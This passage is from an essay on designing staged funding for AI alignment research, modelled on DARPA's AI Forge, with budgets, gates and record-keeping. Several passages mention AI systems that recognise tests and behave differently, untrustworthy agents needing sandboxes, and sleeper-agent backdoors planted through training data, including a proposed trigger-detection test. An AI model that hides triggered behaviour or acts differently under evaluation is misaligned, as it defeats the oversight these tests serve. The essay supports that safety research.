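| Automated interpretability at scale | Secure sandboxing for agentic AI | Active defense protocols for multi-agent systems |
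| Agentic AI interpretability for auditable autonomy | Operational runtime control and automated intervention | Hardening continual learning systems |
| Evaluation of AI systems for scientific discovery | Predictive evaluation for mission assurance | Credible benchmarking for adversarial robustness |

Interpretability means making an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. Control means ensuring that the system does what its operators intend and that they can correct it. Robustness means keeping the system reliable when someone deliberately attacks it.

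Several of the challenges are central problems in alignment research. The steerability challenge deals with systems that learn the wrong goal in training, or a goal that works in training but fails in a new situation. The sandboxing challenge is about how to contain an AI agent that may be untrustworthy. The predictive evaluation challenge deals with systems that recognize a test and behave differently during it. Other challenges, such as tracking where software components came from, are closer to ordinary computer security.

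#### The money and the selection

In its request for information from universities, DARPA said it expected to make several awards each year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or higher and lasting up to a year. The first round had a lower cap of $1.5 million including overheads, with computing costs on top, and awards lasted 12 months, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website.

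AI Forge's overall budget is less clear. An undated Department of War release, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists AI Forge at $40 million, with no time period, among joint projects with the National Science Foundation. That would pay for about 26 awards at the first round's cap, but only if none of it went to computing or administration.

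Nearly 130 organizations answered the request for information, according to DARPA. A university that wants to compete sends a five-page abstract to Riverside Research, which administers the competition. A council chooses which teams to invite to a "Pitch Day" and then which to fund. A year later, each funded team demonstrates its results to the council.

This puts most of the filtering before the award, when it costs the government little. Universities bear some of the cost, since they generally have to pay for their own travel to Pitch Day. Each university may submit only one abstract, on one challenge. If it sends several, the organizers read only the first that meets the rules. A university with three strong groups therefore has to choose one itself, and the council never sees proposals from the other two.

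Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. An independent alignment research group can't apply on its own, though universities may bring in outside partners with Riverside Research's approval.

GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the program's first round as closed in August 2026, while the company's companion page showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Because awards last a year, the first final demonstrations are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

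#### Changing the questions every six months

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months and has already changed them substantially. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the second round has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, AI assurance. The new area covers how to verify scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts, and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. AI control now includes a challenge on AI systems that carry out research and experiments autonomously.

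Regular revision is a sensible answer to the problem ARIA had. ARIA planned Technical Area 2 around one large award and had to cancel it when the field changed. AI Forge makes smaller commitments and can drop a question at the next revision without cancelling a contract.

But the awards last a year and the list of challenges is revised every six months, so a team could still have half a year of funding left when its challenge disappears from the list. The university would then have to guess whether the subject had become less important or had moved under another heading. For example, evaluating AI systems for scientific discovery was part of interpretability in the first round, and a closely similar subject appears under assurance in the second.

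The challenges also lack the numerical targets that DARPA usually writes into a program's phases. The sandboxing challenge calls for "the strongest possible evidence of security", which gives a council no fixed standard for judging a demonstration. The lack of targets is understandable, since one of the 15 challenges is to invent credible measures of robustness. Each team will therefore probably have to propose its own test, and the council will have to decide before the work begins whether that test is hard enough.

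GovSignals' outline of the process ends with the demonstration and includes no second phase for teams that do well. Successful teams and teams that the council rejected can both apply again in a later round if their work fits that round's challenges. An AI Forge award is similar in length to a long seedling and often more expensive, but no larger program follows it.

### Applying again is not a gate

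Several grants in a row from one funder to the same researcher form a staged program only if the first grant carries a claim on later money.

| Scheme | First commitment | What could follow | Is there a gate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguarded AI, original Technical Area 2 | £1 million for up to five teams | One £18 million award, open to outsiders | Yes, for the £18 million, but not for each team |
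| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | Work in eight-week sprints | Help with real-world use | Unclear, since sprints may only provide feedback |
| AI Forge | 12 months, up to $1.5 million in the first round | A new application | No |

The same distinction matters for alignment funders that mainly give grants, such as the Alignment Project (led by the UK AI Security Institute), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and the Long-Term Future Fund. A renewal is a gate only if the funder has set money aside for it and the researcher knows beforehand what result would release the money. Otherwise the researcher enters a new competition, and may lose because the other applicants are stronger or the budget is smaller that year.

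This uncertainty reduces the value of a small first grant, as it did for the seedling in the worked example. It also makes renewal rates hard to interpret. If a funder makes 100 grants, 60 recipients apply again and 45 of those succeed, the funder could correctly report a renewal rate of 75% of applicants or 45% of all recipients. Readers could not tell from either figure how many projects the funder thought were not worth continuing. Some of the 15 rejected teams may have lost only because the funder had too little money, and some of the 40 that never reapplied may have finished their work or found a better offer, as many of the small companies in Howell's study did when they raised venture capital.

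## Designing a staged scheme for an alignment funder

Besides money reserved for later stages, DARPA's method relies on expert managers with real authority, contracts the agency can let lapse, independent tests, rival teams and a military customer. An alignment funder already has some of these and could buy most of the others, but the customer is the hardest to replace.

### Which parts of the method transfer

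Alignment funders are short of people who can judge the work. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away. According to its *FAR.AI Grant Program* page, it considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate anyone else.

A funder can hire some program managers. Atlas Computing's *Field Strategist* advertisement lists a salary of $140,000 to about $200,000 a year for studying neglected AI risks and planning organizations to deal with them. Two managers at the top of that range would cost about $1.6 million over four years, before benefits. AI companies may offer the same people much more, so a funder might have to attract them with something other than salary. Azoulay and colleagues point out that DARPA and ARPA-E managers often use a fixed-term appointment as a stepping stone to a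 senior post. A respected alignment funder could offer something similar.

Giving managers authority takes no money, but a foundation's board has to give up some of its own. The managers also need enough time for each project. Elliott, the former DARPA manager, told Statecraft that his work included several calls a week, day-long site visits and program meetings every six months that could bring together 200 people. He said one of his mistakes was taking on too many programs at once.

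Alignment funders can easily adopt contracts, and one already uses something close to them. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), pays monthly in arrears once a team has submitted a report on its milestones, according to AISI. It can therefore stop paying partway through a project, which is hard to do after a gift. But a small team with no savings may struggle to cover a month's wages before the money arrives. AISI allows one advance payment in exceptional circumstances, and a funder that wants independent researchers to apply could make this standard for seedlings.

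Alignment funders have been less willing to promise money for later stages. Open Philanthropy (2021) offered up to $750,000 over two years for alignment projects. It said it would not renew these grants but might invite outstanding researchers to apply for larger and longer ones. The Alignment Project offered up to £1 million, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page says a similar program is unlikely in 2026. Researchers who got good results under either grant therefore couldn't plan on further funding, though they might receive it.

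DARPA's Tech Council approves funding for new programs, and a separate Transition Council approves extra money for programs that have achieved their "technical miracle" (DARPA, 2024). An alignment funder could copy this by keeping two budgets and forbidding its managers to spend the second on new seedlings. A foundation with an endowment can make a firmer promise than DARPA can, since it doesn't depend on Congress for next year's money.

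The funder can also pay for independent testing, but it has to keep testing separate from helping. AISI's alignment and control teams can support the projects that the Alignment Project funds, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research institute that backs it. These experts would be well qualified to test the results, but people who have spent a year improving a method will find it hard to judge it fairly. In one of Elliott's programs, one team built the test environment and designed the experiments while other teams built the AI agents.

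The testers may also need access to the most advanced models, because a method that works on a small open model could fail on a larger one. Only AI companies can give that access, so the funder should arrange it before announcing the test.

A funder that wants teams to compete has to give several of them the same question, and may have to recruit some of them itself. Funding many teams doesn't guarantee competition. The Alignment Project's 60 funded projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, according to UK AISI. This variety is useful for exploring a new subject, but a funder can't rank a result in economics against one in learning theory.

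*Industrializing a small field* (2026) argues that AI safety funders rarely recruit established research groups. Researchers studying how to verify AI agreements have borrowed a framework from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, but the essay found no public sign that an AI safety funder had offered the two money to continue the work. If a funder already knows which question it wants answered, recruiting established groups would help a staged scheme more than another open call.

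An alignment funder's lack of a built-in customer is a bigger problem. Elliott says DARPA has one "with very deep pockets". AI companies are the obvious users of alignment research, and they have shown some interest. OpenAI, for example, gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. But a company that pays for research doesn't have to use the results, and it may be less likely to if a safety method makes its models slower or more expensive. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a call for research proposals, says companies often have weaker incentives to pay for basic safety science than for better products.

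A funder can't guarantee that a company will adopt a method, but before the expensive stage it can ask one to name an engineer who will try the method, provide a model to test it on, and explain what result would persuade the company to adopt it. If the company refused, the funder would learn something useful before spending most of the money. A government agency that buys AI systems could play the same role as the company.

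### Proposals for an alignment ARPA

Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, the largest proposal of this kind, proposes that the US government fund a $250 million pilot on models that behave normally until something triggers harmful behaviour. The pilot alone would be far larger than most alignment grants. Red teams would look for ways to plant a sleeper agent by testing how leading AI companies select their training data and adjust their models. Blue teams would assess the existing defences and identify gaps. A new office would lead the effort, which could then grow into a national security program costing several billion dollars.

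The pilot has a clear subject and a likely customer, since the government has good reason to avoid buying sabotaged AI systems. It is less clear what result would stop the larger program. The office would have a strong case for more money if the red teams broke in everywhere, and if they failed, it could argue that real attackers would be more skilled. For the pilot to determine whether the larger program goes ahead, the office would have to decide in advance how strong an attack the companies must withstand to make that program unnecessary.

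Other proposals change how funders find projects. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that an applicant currently has to spot a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and be the right person to carry it out. It suggests separating these jobs. The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, already pays $10,000 for a project proposal that it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project. It then helps find a leader and a funder.

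Paying for proposals separately from the research would fit well with staging. A $10,000 proposal costs about a thirtieth as much as a $300,000 seedling, and once a funder owns a well-defined question, it can give the question to two rival teams. The person who wrote the proposal also has less to gain from a favourable result than a researcher whose salary depends on it.

*How can we enable more science fiction to become reality?* sets out a plan for a private ARPA, with empowered program managers who pay outside researchers. The managers would map the obstacles to a technology, form precise hypotheses about how to remove them, and coordinate the research. A private organization could hire quickly and fund people anywhere, including researchers who refuse military money. But it would have no armed service waiting to use its results, so it would need to find a user for each program.

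### The case against copying DARPA

Azoulay and colleagues give three conditions for an ARPA-style funder. The research should serve a mission, the technology should be at an early stage with room for rapid improvement, and the existing system should be bad at developing it. Much alignment research meets all three, but the last condition does not hold where AI companies are already working hard on the same problem, as they may be for any safety method that also makes a product more reliable. An alignment funder could waste a lot of money by copying DARPA in those areas.

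Staged schemes rely on milestones, which Ben Reinhardt, who has studied DARPA closely, criticizes in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022). He argues that grants tied to milestones, the usual method at the NIH and the National Science Foundation, give researchers little incentive to take risks and burden them with reports. He would rather fund a range of independent research organizations. His objection applies most strongly to monthly milestones. A scheme with two gates in a year and a half can leave researchers alone for most of that time, although they will still know that the gates are coming.

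Another former DARPA manager, whose article Elliott discussed with Statecraft, thinks the United States has enough ARPAs but lacks organizations to scale up technologies that work. Elliott replied that Congress seems more willing to fund research when "ARPA" is in the name, and that more research is worth having. That reply doesn't help a private alignment funder, which doesn't need to persuade Congress. If AI companies ignore existing alignment methods, paying for 20 new ones will achieve little.

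Elliott also warned that copying DARPA's name isn't enough. He said that people who worked at HSARPA, the Department of Homeland Security's version of DARPA, largely blame its failure on the lack of a clear mission. "Make AI safe" would also be too vague a mission, because it would not help a manager decide what to reject.

The most basic objection is that nobody knows which parts of the DARPA method matter. Adam Russell, a former DARPA manager, led ARPA-H, the US health agency modeled on DARPA, when it began in 2022. In Issues in Science and Technology (2023), he recalls worrying that it would become a "cargo cult" that imitated DARPA's appearance without its substance. He found that advice about ARPAs consists mostly of untested predictions, some of which conflict. For example, new agencies are advised to end many ideas early but also to avoid stopping the good ones.

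Nobody has shown whether staged funding or ordinary grants work better for alignment research. This is a reason to start with a staged scheme small enough that its failure would do little harm, and to record the results.

### A $30 million scheme

Suppose a funder has $30 million for one question, such as how to detect hidden behaviour in an AI model. It could divide the money as follows:

| Use | Teams | Funding per team | Total |
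| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month seedlings | 20 | $0.3 million | $6 million |
| One-year second stage | 5 | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Final stage | 2 | $6 million | $12 million |
| Two months' wind-down pay | 18 | $0.1 million or $0.25 million | $2.25 million |
| Independent testing | All | Rises with each stage | $2.25 million |

The wind-down pay funds each stopped team for two more months at the same monthly rate. The 15 teams that stop after their seedlings get $100,000 each, and the three that stop after the second stage get $250,000 each. The testing money could pay for $30,000 of tests on each seedling, $150,000 on each second-stage team and $450,000 on each finalist. The $30 million excludes the managers' salaries.

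These numbers closely fit the earlier worked example. If two of the 20 ideas are good and each gate is as accurate as the seedling in that example, then on average about five teams reach the second stage and two reach the last, including 1.28 with good ideas.

Taking one team through all three stages costs $7.8 million. If the funder chose its teams at the start and funded them all to the end, it could afford just under four, with an average of 0.38 good ideas among them. Staging therefore fully funds more than three times as many good ideas for the same money.

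That advantage depends on how accurate the tests are. If they did no better than chance, the two finalists would include only 0.2 good ideas on average, about half as many as direct funding would. Cutting the $2.25 million for testing would be risky because the tests determine how the other $27.75 million is spent. The calculation also assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. If the second test had the same weaknesses as the first, more bad ideas would reach the end.

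The funder can't count on exactly five seedlings passing. The next table shows how the cost changes:

| What happens | Research | Testing | Wind-down pay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As planned | $25.5 million | $2.25 million | $2.25 million | $30 million |
| Eight teams continue, two reach the final stage | $30 million | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | $35.4 million |
| Eight teams continue, one reaches the final stage | $24 million | $2.25 million | $2.95 million | $29.2 million |
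| No team continues | $6 million | $0.6 million | $2 million | $8.6 million |
| AI companies solve the problem before the second gate | $13.5 million | $1.35 million | $2.75 million | $17.6 million |

#### When too many seedlings pass

If eight seedlings deserve to continue, the funder needs another $4.5 million for research and about $0.9 million for testing and wind-down pay. If each seedling has an independent 26% chance of passing, as in the worked example, there is a 12% chance that at least eight pass and a 42% chance that more than five do.

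The funder could continue only the best five, but that would stop three teams that had done what it asked. It could also fund all eight and keep only one finalist, which fits the budget but leaves that finalist without a rival in the most expensive stage. A better solution is to ask another funder beforehand to pledge about $5.4 million, payable only if eight teams pass. Money for eight teams would be enough about 95% of the time.

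The funder should state in its call for proposals whether passing a test guarantees the next award or only qualifies a team to compete for it. Researchers may accept either rule, but they will have good reason to feel cheated if the funder switches from the guarantee to the competition after the results arrive.

#### When none pass

If none of the 20 pass, the funder has spent $8.6 million and still has $21.4 million. With a 26% pass rate, this would happen about once in 400 rounds, so the funder should suspect that the ideas were much weaker than it expected or that the test was too hard. It can check the test by running it on a method that experts already know works. If that method fails too, the test is probably too hard.

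A funder would do better to keep the money and try again with different ideas than to promote the five best of the failed seedlings because the money is there. Holding back will be hard, especially for a funder that has to spend its budget by the end of the year. A second round of ten seedlings, with three teams in the second stage and one in the last, would cost about $15.9 million.

#### When AI companies get there first

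AI companies may solve the problem while the scheme is running. If this happens just before the second gate, the funder can stop all five remaining teams and save $12.4 million. ARIA made a similar choice when it cancelled its £18 million award. If it happens a month later, the funder will already have committed $12 million to the two finalists. A two-year final stage should therefore include an option to stop after the first year, which would save $2.5 million per team after two months of wind-down pay.

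A company's announcement is weak evidence that it has solved the problem. The company might have tested its method only on its own models, or might keep the details secret. The funder already has independent testers, so before ending the scheme it could offer to have them examine the method. If the company refuses, some of the outside research may still be worth finishing.

The funder could also spread its awards across different approaches. Twenty seedlings that all use the same approach may become obsolete at once, which is less likely with a mixture. Correlated ideas also make both extremes in the table more likely than the earlier percentages suggest, since one new model could help or ruin many teams' work at the same time.

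### Where a hard gate suits and where it doesn't

A hard gate suits research with a target that outsiders can measure. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to 21 areas of technical AI safety research, includes several suitable topics. In one group of topics, a blue team tries to make an AI system follow a safety rule very reliably. A red team then looks for cases where the system breaks the rule, which gives the funder a result that the blue team doesn't control.

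To test detection of hidden behaviour, the testers could prepare 20 models and plant a secret trigger in ten of them. They would choose the triggers only after each team had submitted its detection method. To pass, a method would have to flag at least eight of the ten altered models and no more than two of the clean ones.

| Altered models the method can detect | Clean models it wrongly accuses | Chance of passing |
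| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 86% |
| 70% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 0.3% |

Failing such a test justifies stopping a team, as long as the planted triggers resemble the dangerous behaviour the funder cares about. A harmful goal that a model developed during ordinary training might be much harder to catch, so the funder should treat a pass as permission to run a harder test, with more varied triggers and larger models, rather than as proof that the method works.

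A mathematician studying when a trained system will keep the same goal in unfamiliar situations might have several failed proofs and a better definition of "goal" after six months. These could lead to an important theory or to nothing, and even another expert might not be able to tell which. If the funder demanded a theorem by month six, she could meet the requirement by choosing an easy one.

A longer grant makes more sense here. It might pay $200,000 a year for three years, with a discussion every six months, but the funder would not decide whether to stop until the end of the second year. The Howard Hughes appointments, with their lenient first review, are a better model than PENG. The whole grant would cost $600,000, which is only twice the cost of one seedling and a tenth of one final-stage award, so a separate feasibility study would save little.

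These grants would also make the funder less dependent on current methods. OpenAI supports outside conceptual work partly because today's dominant approaches may not scale. Schmidt Sciences looks for approaches that will not become obsolete as AI changes. A theory that covers many kinds of AI system is more likely to apply to a new model than a tool built for the current one.

One organization can manage both kinds of research, as the National Academies suggest. But it should keep the budgets separate, because a detection tool with a test score will usually look like a safer investment than an unfinished theory.

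A theoretical project can enter the staged scheme later, once it makes a testable prediction. If the mathematician predicts that a certain kind of training will cause models to change goals, an independent team can train models that way and check. She would then have a reason to ask for millions of dollars, and the funder could reasonably set a gate at that point.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

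A funder that renews every project is no longer using its gates to choose between them. In the $30 million example, continuing all 20 seedlings would leave about $1.2 million for each team, including testing, and nothing for a final stage. Even ten passes should cause concern, because with a 26% pass rate, ten or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The group may be unusually good, but the funder should first check whether the test was too easy.

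A low renewal rate can hide a similar problem if managers rewrite targets after seeing the results. Russell makes a related complaint about the Heilmeier questions, which he has seen managers use to justify decisions they had already made by instinct. A simple check is to count how many of the continuing teams met their original targets. If five teams continue but only one met its original target, the gate depended mainly on the managers' judgement, which may be good but is not a strict test.

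Safe topics are harder to spot, because researchers can describe cautious proposals as bold. Before each round, the managers could estimate each project's chance of success and the chance that AI companies will do the work anyway. If both estimates rise from one round to the next, the scheme is probably attracting work that doesn't need its funding. Russell reports an unofficial view among ARPA veterans that about 5% to 30% of programs should succeed. A scheme in which 80% of projects succeed is probably taking too little risk, although the range is folklore rather than a measured optimum.

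Pressure from backers can have the same effect. Russell warns that an agency's backers often want results within months, which pushes the agency towards problems that already have an obvious solution. A foundation that promises its donors a success story every year may choose the same kind of project without noticing.

The last sign is that seedlings succeed but no money is left to fund the winners. It is the easiest sign to check and may be the most common. A manager who likes starting projects can cause this by paying for 30 seedlings instead of 20. The extra ten would cost $3.3 million with testing, plus wind-down pay, and would raise the expected number of passes from about five to about eight, leaving less money for more winners. The funder can prevent this by checking that its reserve can cover the expected passes before it signs each new award.

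### Records for judging the decisions later

ARPA-E's records were not enough to determine whether it stopped too few projects. An alignment funder can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding what to record before it makes its first award, because most of the information is easy to collect at the time but almost impossible to reconstruct later.

For each project, the funder should keep:

- the original target and test, with the date, and every later change with the reason for it
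- the manager's estimate of the chance of success at the start and at each gate, written down before the test results arrive
- the raw test results, including those from existing methods on the same test
- the cost of finishing and the best alternative use of the money at the time of the decision
- the main reason for stopping, such as a failed test, a better outside solution, a lost user, a problem in the team or a lack of money
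- what happened to the idea and the researchers over the next five years

The funder could check the managers' judgement by computing the Brier score of their estimates, as IARPA did in its forecasting tournament. If projects that a manager rated at 30% succeed about 30% of the time, the funder can rely on that manager more. This will take several rounds, because five or even 20 projects are too few to tell good judgement from luck.

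False stops will be even harder to measure. In the example, the first gate stops about 15 teams per round, of which an average of only 0.4 have good ideas. A funder could check for false stops by following all the stopped teams, and several funders could combine their records. This would cost much less than continuing a randomly chosen failed seedling at $1.5 million, with only about a 3% chance that it would turn out to be a good idea.

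Close decisions give the funder a better opportunity to measure the effect of its funding. If six teams have almost the same score and there is money for three, the funder could draw lots among them and then follow all six. Any later difference between the winners and losers would be easier to trace to the funding than in Howell's study of small companies, because chance alone would have chosen the winners. The funder would need many draws for a clear answer, but it would lose little by choosing at random among teams with such similar scores.

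Records can also make an organization easier to attack. Russell thinks this is one reason ARPAs avoid studying their failures, especially since their staff leave after a few years and can't defend them. An alignment funder would have to publish an estimate that a project had a 15% chance of success and later admit that it failed, while critics asked why it had spent the money. It could publish all the estimates together at the start, so that readers expect most of the projects to fail. It could also give each team it stops funding a written reason and let the team publish a reply.

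Some results may be too dangerous to release, such as a reliable way to hide a trigger in a model. The funder could withhold the method but still publish the target, its decision and the reason for it. Outsiders could then see how often the funder stopped work and why, and trusted reviewers could examine what was withheld.
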